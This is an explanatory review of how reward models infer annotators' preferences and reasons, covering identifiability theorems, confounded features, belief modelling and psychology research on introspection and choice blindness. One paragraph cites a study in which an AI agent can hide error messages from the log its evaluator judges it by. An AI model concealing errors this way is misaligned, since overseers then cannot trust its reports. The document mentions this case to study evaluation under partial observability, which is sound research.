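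Because these equations are not linear, they can have several solutions even when there are enough of them. Zhang and colleagues rewrite them as polynomials and use a theorem from algebraic geometry, which implies that almost every case has exactly two solutions if every case has at least two and one suitably chosen numerical example has exactly two. The two solutions that always exist are the true types and the same types with their labels swapped. They used algebra software to check one example with five items, then extended the proof one item at a time, because each new item adds only two unknowns, which solve linear equations.

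The exceptions may be mathematically rare but still important in practice. One is a population split into two equal and opposite camps, which is what many people mean by a divided public. Populations close to an exception are identifiable, but only with a great deal of data. Suppose 55 percent of annotators have a weight of +1 and 45 percent have a weight of −1. The longer response wins 52.3 percent of the time when it is one unit longer and 53.8 percent when it is two units longer. A single type with a weight of 0.09 gives the same 52.3 percent for the first pair and 54.6 percent for the second. Even if the first rate were known exactly, about 15,500 people would have to judge the second pair to distinguish 53.8 from 54.6 percent by two standard errors.

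Careless answers or a slightly different curve could easily produce a discrepancy of that size. With more than five items, the surplus equations allow some check on the assumed form. For example, six items give 15 rates for 11 unknowns.

The theorem suits chatbot rankings better than most data for training reward models. In a chatbot ranking, the items are the chatbots, and people compare the same ones repeatedly. In most reward-model data, each prompt has only two responses, so it supplies a single choice rate for three unknowns, namely each of the two types' score differences and the types' relative size. Identifying these would require assumptions that connect scores across prompts, such as a shared weight on length, and the theorem does not cover those.

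### Comparing three responses at once

Asking annotators to rank three responses gives more information than three separate anonymous comparisons, because the ranking shows which preferences belong to the same person. If half of all annotators rank the responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same is true if half rank them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A. Anonymous pairwise choices can't distinguish these two populations, but a single round of rankings can, since the middle response is always B in the first population and C in the second.

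In a 2025 revision of their work, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, whose version of EM fits a chatbot to each type, prove more generally that two-way comparisons are not enough to identify the mix of preferences among annotators in their setting. They also prove that rankings of three or more responses can be enough. Their "ternary" preferences are rankings of three responses, not choices with a third option for "no preference".

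Richer answers also reduce the number of items needed. Zhang and colleagues show that two types are generically identifiable from four items instead of five when people choose the best of three or rank the whole list. Full rankings also allow many more types to be identified. According to results surveyed by Fang and colleagues, when everyone ranks ten items completely, up to 24 types are generically identifiable under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, although strict identifiability already fails at six types.

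### How many repeats are enough

A developer who does not want to assume a small number of types needs more than one choice from each person. Aiyer and Shao (2026) work out how many in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* They want to rank chatbots by average score across users and tasks, where every score lies between 0 and 1. Users may differ in any way. Each sampled user compares one pair of chatbots on one task d times, and the choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with a known amount of noise.

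Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang showed earlier that one comparison per user is not enough, however many users take part. Two comparisons per user would separate the populations in the ibuprofen example, because people disagree with themselves 50 percent of the time in the first population and 30 percent in the second. But other pairs of populations would look the same after two comparisons, and still others after three.

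This happens because the data determine only the population averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵈ, where p is a user's probability of choosing the first chatbot and d is the number of choices each user makes. The probability of any sequence of d choices is a polynomial in p of degree d, but the score difference is proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)), which is not a polynomial. Aiyer and Shao construct two populations that agree on all d averages but rank the chatbots in opposite orders.

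Fortunately, polynomials approximate this logarithm very well. It equals an infinite sum:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = (p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …

Each term can be interpreted directly. For example, p³ is the probability that the first chatbot wins three times in a row. With d repeats, a researcher can estimate the first d terms, and the error from leaving out the rest shrinks exponentially as d grows. At one typical noise level, where a score difference of 1 gives a 73 percent chance of winning, Aiyer and Shao's formula gives an upper bound on the error of 0.19 with five repeats, 0.02 with ten and 0.0005 with twenty.

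The number of repeats therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between two chatbots' average scores. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better in the worst case. An obvious method is to estimate each user's score difference, limit the estimate to the possible range from −1 to 1, and average over users. But when the true difference is 1, chance errors can only lower the estimate, so the average is too low however many users there are. Correcting this just by adding repeats takes a number proportional to 1/Δ². For a gap of 0.01, 1/Δ² is 10,000, while the logarithm of 1/Δ is 4.6, ignoring constants in both cases.

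One of their algorithms decides at random when to stop asking each user, and gives more weight to the longer sequences to compensate. In simulations it used between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per user on average, though a few users had to answer many more. A January 2024 dataset from Chatbot Arena had a similar average of fewer than three votes per user (240,000 votes from 90,000 users), but these were not repeated comparisons of the same two chatbots on the same task.

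The number of users needed is still large and grows roughly as 1/Δ². The result assumes that a user's repeated choices are independent, so memory could distort it too. Since the items are chatbots, a researcher could show newly generated responses each time, so users would have less to remember.

### Why the results do not conflict

These theorems appear to disagree about anonymous data. Their assumptions about identities and about the form of the model explain most of the difference.

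| Result | Links between one person's choices | Assumed form | What unlimited data determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saravanan and colleagues, forced choices | None | No scores, each comparison separate | Average preference only |
| Saravanan and colleagues, repeats and a "no preference" button | Same question twice | No scores, independent repeats | All three quantities |
| Shirali and colleagues | None | Types with scores, continuous curve | No guaranteed ranking by average score |
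| Zhang and colleagues | None | Exactly two Bradley-Terry types, five or more items | Both types and their sizes, with rare exceptions |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | One ranking of three or more responses | General mix of preferences | The mix of preferences |
| Aiyer and Shao | d repeats of one comparison | Any mix of users, Bradley-Terry with known noise | The ranking by average score, if gaps are large enough for d |

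Saravanan and colleagues treat every comparison separately, so a 50-50 split on one pair gives no information about any other pair. Zhang and colleagues connect the pairs through each type's scores, which supplies the information needed to identify the types. This inference is valid if there are two types and each follows a Bradley-Terry curve. If the population has three types, or its members choose according to some other rule, the fitted types may not correspond to anyone.

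The results of Zhang and colleagues and Shirali and colleagues conflict for a different reason. A developer who knew both types' scores and sizes could easily compute the average score. But Shirali and colleagues ask for a guarantee that covers every population, while Zhang and colleagues' generic identifiability allows exceptions. A developer who relies on the more optimistic theorem assumes that there are only two types and that they are not close to mirror images of each other.

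For someone designing a new dataset, the safest of these measures is to record which annotator made each choice, because researchers can then observe what they would otherwise have to assume about people. Pseudonymous ID numbers are enough. Having the same annotators repeat a small share of the comparisons after a delay would help show how much of the disagreement lasts.

### From a type to its reasons

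Suppose a company does all of this and finds two groups of annotators, one that always chooses the short ibuprofen answer and one that always chooses the long one. The company knows who belongs to each group, but people in the same group may still have different reasons, because all the results above concern only the probabilities of choices.

Persistence doesn't distinguish deep reasons from shallow ones either. An annotator who wrongly believes that the long answer misdescribes how the drugs interact will reject it every time until somebody corrects her. Another may care deeply that patients understand their medicines and still give a different answer each week, because she thinks the two responses help patients understand about equally well.

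## Why different reasons can fit the same choices

Even if a company could collect unlimited choices from a single annotator whose tastes never changed, it might not learn her reasons. Differences between people would no longer matter, and chance variation would average out. But two features of the responses may always vary together, she may act on beliefs that nobody recorded, and some of her choices may be mistakes.

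### Features that vary together

Let the annotator give a weight of a to length and c to citations, and suppose that in her dataset each extra unit of length always brings one extra unit of citations. When one response is a unit longer than the other, its score is higher by

a × 1 + c × 1 = a + c

If she picks the longer response 73 percent of the time, a + c is 1. She may like length and ignore citations (a = 1, c = 0), or like citations and ignore length (a = 0, c = 1). She may also dislike length but like citations enough to outweigh that (a = −1, c = 2). All three descriptions predict every choice in the dataset equally well.

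Comparing a short, well-cited answer with a longer, less-cited one would distinguish the three descriptions. If the first answer is one unit shorter and has one more unit of citations, its score is higher by c − a. The annotator would pick it 27 percent of the time under the first description, 73 percent under the second and 95 percent under the third. The sum and difference of the two weights determine both of them.

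Real features are rarely perfectly correlated, so enough data would separate their effects, but it may take a great deal. In a linear regression with two features, the variance of each estimated weight is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the features. Compared with uncorrelated features, a correlation of 0.6 multiplies the data needed for the same precision by about 1.6, and a correlation of 0.99 multiplies it by about 50.

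Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured how this affects reward models. They took UltraFeedback responses rated for truthfulness and for following instructions, and generated choices from a rule that weighted truthfulness at ¼ and instruction-following at ¾. They then trained reward models on sets of pairs that differed in how strongly the two ratings were correlated. The table shows the models' percentage accuracy on new pairs.

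| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs with the same correlation | 69.3 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| New pairs with a negative correlation | 64.5 | 62.0 | 59.7 | 57.8 |

Even the model trained without any correlation did worse on the pairs with a negative correlation, but the gap grew from 4.8 to 9.8 points as the training correlation rose. Checking only ordinary held-out accuracy would have shown a loss of less than two points. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63.

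An earlier study, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), found much worse failures despite high accuracy. It trained reward models on 52,326 synthetic preferences about simulated robots. In one task, a robot had to bring a spoon to a patient's mouth. The reward model ranked 97.6 percent of new pairs correctly, but a robot trained on its scores succeeded in only 60 percent of attempts, compared with 99 percent for a robot trained on the true reward. In two other tasks, accuracy was above 92 percent and success was 10 percent or less. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the patient from the front, so moving the spoon from front to back usually brought it closer to the mouth. The model learned to reward that movement even when the spoon went past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

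*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on choices that could reflect either of two preferences. A model reads up to 40 choices by a user who, for example, always picks a formal option that avoids harm over an informal one that promotes justice. It then predicts whether the user would pick an informal option that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice. On average, the nine models tested predicted the option with the same value as the earlier choices only 30 percent of the time. The earlier choices fit both predictions equally well, so this figure shows which explanation the models assume when the evidence favors neither, although Ashkinaze and colleagues regard it as a failure to learn deeper values.

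### Different beliefs and values, the same score

The two ibuprofen answers differ by 190 words, which counts here as one unit of length. Suppose the annotator gives accuracy a weight of 2 and thinks A's probability of being correct is 0.3 higher than B's. She then scores A higher by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Another annotator cares only about brevity, with a weight of 0.6 per unit, so she also scores A higher by 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Both pick A 65 percent of the time. If the first annotator believes each extra unit of length lowers the probability of a correct answer by 0.3, their choice probabilities will match on all other pairs too.

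Brevity can also be a means to something else. A third annotator may want patients to read the warning, with a weight of 3, and think the short answer raises the probability that they will by 0.2. The difference is again 0.6. A reward model may then score brevity as if people wanted it for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) traces this confusion of means with ends to people choosing partly by the results they expect, as when a buyer compares two cars by how well each will age.

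Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, put beliefs into the scoring rule. They assume that an evaluator's score for what she sees is

score = sum over features of (how strongly she believes the feature is present) × (how much she values it)

If researchers know an annotator's beliefs, they can often work out her values. In one example, a child called Alice rates four stories, and the researchers know how much rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral instruction she sees in each. Her ratings give four equations for four unknown weights. Solving them shows that she likes non-linear storytelling (weight 2) and scariness (1) and dislikes moral instruction (−1) and rule-breaking (−2).

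The method fails when the evaluator never perceives a feature, as in another example where she rates code without noticing that one program has a security vulnerability. She believes none of the programs has a vulnerability, so her ratings are consistent with any weight on vulnerabilities, including one that rewards them. Adding a program whose vulnerability she does notice determines the weight, even if she still misses the other one. More generally, Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the features she believes she sees, combined across all her observations, can reproduce the true features of everything the AI might do.

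Their proof needs a correct model of what she believes, including which vulnerability she missed. They concede that nobody can specify this model exactly. They suggest approximating it with a language model's internal features, but have not tested the idea. Most of their theory also assumes that evaluators give numerical scores, and they cover choices in an appendix.

Evaluators may also see only part of what an AI did. In an example from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), an evaluator judges an AI agent by a log of its software installation, and the agent can hide error messages. An empty log may mean that nothing went wrong or that the agent hid an error. Two evaluators who dislike errors equally will judge the same log differently if only one of them suspects that the agent hid something.

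People's choices also depend on what they believe the AI can do. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues describe a choice between a car's short route along a cliff and a longer, safer one. Someone who picks the cliff road may care more about speed than safety, or may trust the car to stay on the road. The researchers also primed human participants to change their beliefs about an agent's abilities, and the participants' preferences changed significantly. This is direct evidence that people's choices can change without a change in their values.

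### Preferences or mistakes

Suppose the annotator compares many pairs in which one answer is accurate and the other contains a false claim, and she picks the accurate one 70 percent of the time. She may notice every false claim but give accuracy a modest weight of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Or she may miss 60 percent of the false claims and pick at random in those pairs, but always choose the accurate answer when she notices the false claim, which also gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70 percent. Collecting more pairs of the same kind would estimate the 70 percent more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

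Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is completely general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases. Even an observer who knows exactly what she would do in every situation knows only the result of applying p to R.

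The argument begins with the fact that any reward function fits any behavior, given a suitable planner. One can always pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed actions. Scientists usually choose among explanations that fit by preferring the simplest, so the next step asks which pairs are simple. At least three absurd ones are:

- She wants nothing, and follows a fixed rule that happens to produce her choices.
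- She wants to make exactly the choices she makes, and is perfectly rational.
- She wants to avoid exactly the choices she makes, and always does the worst thing by her own standards.

A program for any of these explanations needs little more than a description of her behavior, and no explanation can be much simpler, since each has to reproduce that behavior. A realistic explanation must also describe the form and strength of her biases. For example, people will pay different amounts for a product after thinking about an irrelevant number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a preference for simplicity would favor the absurd explanations. Even if it did not, reversing the signs of both R and p gives an explanation in which she wants the opposite, with almost the same complexity.

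The claim that realistic explanations are more complex is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. Complexity also depends on the programming language, and one can invent a language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest. The argument is only that this won't happen in any reasonable language.

People nevertheless judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, draw on a similar source of assumptions when they use a language model to narrow the possible reasons to plausible ones.

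The Bradley-Terry model also makes such an assumption, namely that an annotator is more likely to pick the response she values more. This assumption, rather than evidence from the choices themselves, rules out an annotator who always picks the response she likes least.

### What the assumed pattern of mistakes reveals

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much one can learn under such an assumption. They study multi-step tasks in which a reward function scores each step, and they call the function partially identifiable if unlimited data narrow down the candidates but leave more than one.

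If people compare fragments of any length and follow the Bradley-Terry rule, their choices determine the reward of every step that can occur. If they compare only complete sequences, different ways of dividing the reward among the steps can fit the same choices. For example, a two-turn conversation with a total score of 3 might have earned 1 for the first reply and 2 for the second, or the other way round. We therefore cannot always tell from comparisons of whole conversations which reply an annotator valued.

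An annotator who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more about the size of the differences between her scores than one who never does. If an annotator always picks the higher-scoring response, scores of 0, 1 and 2 for three responses fit her choices as well as 0, 1 and 100. If her choices follow the Bradley-Terry rule instead, picking the higher-scoring response 73 percent of the time implies a difference of about 1, and 95 percent implies a difference of about 3.

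Skalse and colleagues stress that this extra information depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Suppose an annotator picks the better answer in 73 percent of medical pairs and 95 percent of recipe pairs. Under the model, the differences in the recipe pairs matter three times as much to her. But she may care more about the medical differences and find them harder to see.

Ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended application. A developer who will only rank answers in which citations increase with length needs just the sum of the weights, a + c, but anyone who wants to report the annotator's reason needs to know each weight separately.

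### The inversion problem

Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, make a related argument about algorithms that learn from human behavior. Many of these algorithms are meant to reflect a mental state, such as what people want or what an expert knows. But their data contain only behavior, which also depends on habit, fatigue and lapses of self-control. An algorithm can therefore get better at predicting behavior without getting better at inferring the mental state. Inferring the state requires a model of how it produces behavior, just as sonar requires a model of how sound travels through water to turn echoes into distances.

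Their main example is an imaginary "smart pantry" that orders food according to what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and has been limiting himself to small bags. The pantry learns that he eats whatever is there, so it orders larger bags. More data would improve its forecasts but make the problem worse.

An audit of Facebook's Feed found that it ranked posts from friends of another race lower, although users said in a survey that they valued those posts just as much. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more deliberately, did not show the same pattern. The two systems differ in other ways too, but in a laboratory experiment, time pressure also seemed to increase the bias.

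Data on how people made their choices can help. Kleinberg et al. cite research suggesting that radiologists' errors may be as much as 25 percent more common at the end of a shift. As far as they know, developers of automated diagnosis don't usually record how long the doctor had been working. A company could easily record how long annotators had been working and how long each comparison took. Correcting for these factors can be useful even if the correction is imperfect. Search engines, for example, improved their rankings by allowing for people's tendency to click on results near the top.

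However, Kleinberg et al. define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, which may differ from the reasons for their actual choices. If a tired annotator picked A because she liked its tone, a perfect inversion in their sense might show that she prefers accuracy. That preference could be the right one to train a chatbot on, but it would be the wrong explanation for why she picked A.

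### When a feature's effect is causal

Even a researcher who is content to learn what causes choices needs several assumptions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat each prompt with its two responses like a treatment in a medical trial, and the annotator's choice as the outcome. Three standard assumptions allow an observed association to count as a causal effect:

- Consistency: the recorded choice is the one the annotator would make if she received that prompt and those responses.
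- Unconfoundedness: nothing unrecorded affects both which texts an annotator sees and what she would choose.
- Positivity: every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of coming up.

No dataset could cover every possible text, so two assumptions about features replace positivity. Latent sufficiency means that the features include everything about the texts that affects the scores. It fails if the annotator rejects an answer because of a false claim that no feature represents. Latent positivity means that every combination of features can occur. It fails if long answers always have more citations. These assumptions are enough for a causal reading but not strictly necessary, and data from several settings can sometimes make up for a failure.

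Unconfoundedness often fails when people write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialized questions, receive more technical answers and also prefer them. Suppose experts pick the more technical of two answers 80 percent of the time and everyone else does so 30 percent of the time. If experts write 90 percent of the prompts that lead to such pairs, the technical answer wins 75 percent of the recorded choices. In a population where 20 percent of people are experts, the technical answer would win only 40 percent of choices between the same pairs.

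Confounding can also occur within one person's choices. An annotator may ask about medicines when a relative is ill and she wants caution, and about recipes when she is relaxed and wants ideas. Her choices would then make it look as if she wants caution from medical answers in general, when she wanted it because she was worried.

To measure the effect on reward models, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version of HH-RLHF to which Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels, giving each pair one verdict for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. They varied how often the annotator's objective matched the type of prompt. When they always matched, as in the original data, the models learned to predict verdicts on matching prompts well, but every model scored just under 55 percent on mismatched prompts, such as a harmful request judged for helpfulness.

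Accuracy on mismatched prompts rose as the training data included more of them. It also rose when the model learned one shared representation of the texts with separate scores for each objective, and again when training discouraged that representation from revealing the objective. Neither change made the models accurate on mismatched prompts when the training data contained none. The experiment was easier than most real cases because the models received the annotator's objective as an input, and ordinary datasets seldom record it.

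### Collecting choices that separate the explanations

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting pairs of answers that differ in a single feature. As in the intervention test, an editor changes only the length of an answer. This separates the effect of length from that of citations, as long as nothing else the annotator cares about changes. The result may also depend on the rest of the text. If the annotator likes brevity only in answers that include the warning, the average effect of brevity depends on how many of the test answers include it.

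If a company assigns prompts to annotators at random, experts no longer judge mostly technical answers. But this assumes that people judge answers to a stranger's question as they would judge answers to their own, and someone who doesn't need the answer may care less whether it is right. Random assignment also leaves length and citations as closely linked as before. To separate their effects, the company could have the chatbot write short and long answers, with few and with many citations at each length, and choose at random which two to show.

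Neither method fully separates beliefs from values. A shorter answer may seem more confident to the annotator, and therefore more likely to be correct. An edited pair would then show that length affects her choice, but not whether she values brevity or accuracy. Researchers can address this by changing her beliefs. The table gives the percentage of choices for A under each of the three explanations that produced a difference of 0.6, assuming each change has only its intended effect.

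| Situation | She values accuracy and thinks A more accurate | She values brevity | She wants patients to read the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| A trusted expert says A and B are equally accurate | 50 | 65 | 65 |
| The user is a pharmacist who will read either answer in full | 65 | 65 | 50 |
| B is cut to the length of A and seems no more accurate than before | 65 | 50 | 50 |

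A similar test can distinguish mistakes from preferences. If researchers highlight false claims before the annotator chooses, someone who had been missing them will reject nearly all the answers that contain them. Someone who had noticed them but gave accuracy little weight will still pick those answers about 30 percent of the time. The highlighting must not suggest which answer the researchers want, or both kinds of annotator will change their choices.

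Asking the annotator directly how likely each answer is to be correct takes less effort. Kleinberg et al. suggest using a small survey to learn how behavior relates to mental states, then applying the result to a much larger dataset if the relationship holds there too. With the annotator's estimates for many pairs, a regression could separate the weight she gives to accuracy from the weight she gives to brevity, as long as her estimates aren't determined by length alone.

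This relies on her reporting the beliefs she had when she chose. An annotator who picked A for its brevity may decide afterwards that it was also more accurate, and her estimates would then make it look as if she chose it for accuracy. Asking for her estimates before she chooses avoids this problem, but it also draws her attention to accuracy. In Dietrich and List's theory, that alone can change which answer she prefers.

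## How accurately people report their own reasons

Researchers could ask annotators for their reasons instead of inferring them. If annotators answered accurately, researchers could also use the answers to check any method that infers reasons from choices. For about fifty years, psychologists have studied how well people can explain their own choices, and have found everything from near-total failure to high accuracy.

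### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known example of people misreporting their reasons comes from a mock consumer survey. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

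Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their choices by relying on general theories about what usually influences such choices, not by observing their own thinking. Their explanations are therefore accurate when the real influence was noticeable and seems a plausible cause, and wrong otherwise. Another of their experiments supports this account. Students read a passage from a John Updike novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on the passage's emotional impact, but 86 percent of the students who read it believed that it had increased the impact. Students who had read the shorter version predicted almost the same effect, so the reports of those who had read the description were no more accurate than guesses.

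Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The evidence is also about groups, so it doesn't show which individuals were wrong. A quarter of people would have picked the right-most pair by chance, so some of those who picked it and denied the effect of position were probably correct. The favored position also varies between tasks. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists several experiments in which people preferred the middle.

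A shopper who was wrong about the effect of position may still have been right about her motivating reason, since a reason can rest on a false belief. A pair's position may have led her to believe that it had a finer knit, and she may have chosen it for that reason. Or she may have thought of the knit only when the interviewer asked. The experiment can't distinguish these cases.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

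To show that a particular person's explanation of a choice is false, researchers need a way to check it. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) developed one in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to secretly hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) present this method, which they call choice blindness, as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work.

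Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 cases, or 13 percent. Including swaps they mentioned later, the figure was no more than 26 percent. Raters who did not know which photographs had been swapped found the explanations of swapped and unswapped choices equally confident, detailed and emotional. Some participants praised a feature that only the swapped-in face had, so it can't have been their reason for choosing the original. Others described the face they had originally picked. One praised a woman's smile, though the woman in the photograph in front of them was not smiling.

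Johansson and colleagues suggest that people may routinely make up explanations for their choices, even when nobody has tampered with those choices. The explanations for tampered and untampered choices were similar, which is consistent with this possibility but does not establish it. People may sound equally sure whether they remember a reason or invent one, so confidence and detail are poor guides to whether an explanation is true.

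Detection rates also depend heavily on the task. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (2014), participants detected 40.5 percent of 264 manipulations. False feedback may also affect people's preferences. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) cites studies in which people's liking for the swapped-in option increased immediately after the swap. An explanation may therefore reflect a preference that the experiment helped to create.

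### The same test with chatbot responses

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the test to preference annotation. Fifty people recruited through Prolific, an online research platform, each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After some choices, participants saw a new page with one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice. Four times per person, the page showed the response the participant had rejected.

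Participants did not object to 91 percent of the 200 swaps. Language models then classified each justification by which response it described, and Wu reports that the classifications were checked by hand.

| What the participant wrote | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Described the response they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% | Praised details that only the chosen response contained |
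| Described the response they had rejected | 42 | 21% | Praised a list of steps that only the rejected response contained |
| Gave only general praise | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

In the clearest case of a false explanation, a participant compared two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star and picked the one that linked the name to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate, and repeated its claim about the planet's brightness.

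Although 91 percent of the justifications raised no objection, only 21 percent clearly described the wrong response. Of the 111 justifications that raised no objection and matched one of the two responses, 62 percent matched the one the person had actually chosen. These people evidently remembered something about their choice, even with the wrong text in front of them. The justifications that gave only general praise don't show whether their writers remembered anything.

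Twenty of the 50 participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Eleven objected at least once, and another nine described the manipulation only in a questionnaire afterwards. The sample is small, and the 200 swaps were not independent tests, because each person had four. If everyone had the same 9 percent chance of objecting to each swap, about 34 people would never have objected, but the actual number was 39. The published margin of error, which puts the undetected share between 86 and 94 percent, is therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

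The page also showed only one response, so participants could not compare the two again while writing. Wu notes that professional annotation platforms often show both responses, which would presumably make a swap easier to notice. Participants may also have found many of the pairs hard to choose between. They agreed with the original HH-RLHF labels only 56.1 percent of the time, and people may not remember much about a choice they found almost arbitrary.

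The experiment is better evidence about explanations than about the labels used to train reward models, because each swap came after the participant had chosen and did not change the recorded choice. Wu, however, treats the undetected swaps as a warning about those labels. The 91 percent figure is also not an error rate for ordinary justifications, since annotation platforms normally show people the response they picked. The 42 false justifications show that people can write a plausible reason just by looking at the response on the screen. An annotator might do the same with a response she had really chosen, and no one could tell from the dataset.

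### Noticing a swap without reporting it

Choice blindness experiments usually count a swap as undetected if the participant says nothing about it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice more than they report. Forty-one people chose between pairs of photographs on a computer. For eight of each person's pairs, the computer later showed the rejected photograph instead of the chosen one for five seconds and asked them to explain their choice.

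Participants reported 56.4 percent of the 328 swaps at the time. After the researchers revealed the manipulation, participants looked at all the pairs and marked those they believed had been swapped. They identified 92.1 percent of the swaps either at the time or afterwards. They rarely marked unswapped pairs, so guessing can't explain this result. A few may have worked out afterwards that a pair had been swapped by remembering which photograph had appeared and seeing that they preferred the other.

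Pupils tend to widen when people are surprised. When participants saw the photographs, their pupils widened more for swapped ones than for unswapped ones, even when they did not report the swap. There were too few swaps that participants missed both times to show whether their pupils also reacted to those.

Ten participants reported no swaps. Nine of them later said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment, and eight admitted making up reasons for choosing them. Wu's participants may also have knowingly gone along with swaps. Someone who knowingly explains a choice she did not make has not lost track of her reasons, but her explanation will still mislead researchers. An annotation company could reduce this problem by telling people that the page sometimes shows the wrong response and adding a button to report it.

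### When people report their weights accurately

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people how much each of nine labelled attributes had mattered over 100 choices, whereas the experiments described so far had people explain one choice in their own words. Of the 1,144 participants across five studies, 723 chose between homes to rent or between films, and 421 watched someone else's choices. Each option appeared as a table of attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants rated each attribute on a scale from not caring about it at all to basing their choices entirely on it.

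The researchers then estimated the weights from the choices themselves, without assuming that everyone adds up weighted attributes. Some people look at a single attribute, some treat every attribute they consider as equally important, and some note only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. Allowing for these shortcuts and their combinations gave six possible methods of choosing. They fitted all six to each person's choices and averaged the resulting weights according to how probable each method was.

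For each person, the researchers computed the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine fitted weights. A correlation of 1 means the two sets rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Someone who reports every weight at three times its fitted value still gets a correlation of 1, so they also measured the average gap between the two sets.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
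|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Each person's three most heavily weighted attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Average gap, for weights from −1 to 1 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| People who reported their method of choosing correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. But the correlations stayed high when these people were excluded, and people could both identify the attributes they had ignored and rank the ones that mattered most to them. They found it harder to report how they had combined the attributes, although they were right more often than the one in six expected by chance.

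These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home-rental studies to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. But on average they predicted that 36 percent of people would report their method correctly, which was almost exactly right.

### What an observer can work out

A person could report her weights accurately without special access to her own thinking. She might remember that she kept picking large homes and conclude that size mattered to her, or she might assume she cares about the same things as most renters. Accurate reports of this kind are consistent with Nisbett and Wilson's theory.

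Morris and colleagues tested this explanation by showing each of 421 observers all of one earlier participant's choices and paying them according to how accurately they reported that participant's weights. The observers had the same record of choices and similar general knowledge, but they could not draw on what the participant had been thinking. If participants had relied only on the record and general knowledge, the observers should have been just as accurate.

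The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which was lower by 0.17 and 0.25 than that of the people who had made the choices. Those people evidently knew something the observers didn't, and introspection is the most natural explanation. Private knowledge of themselves, such as memories of hating a small apartment, might also have helped, although people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person they watched. Morris and colleagues consider these alternatives to introspection unlikely to explain the whole difference but do not rule them out.

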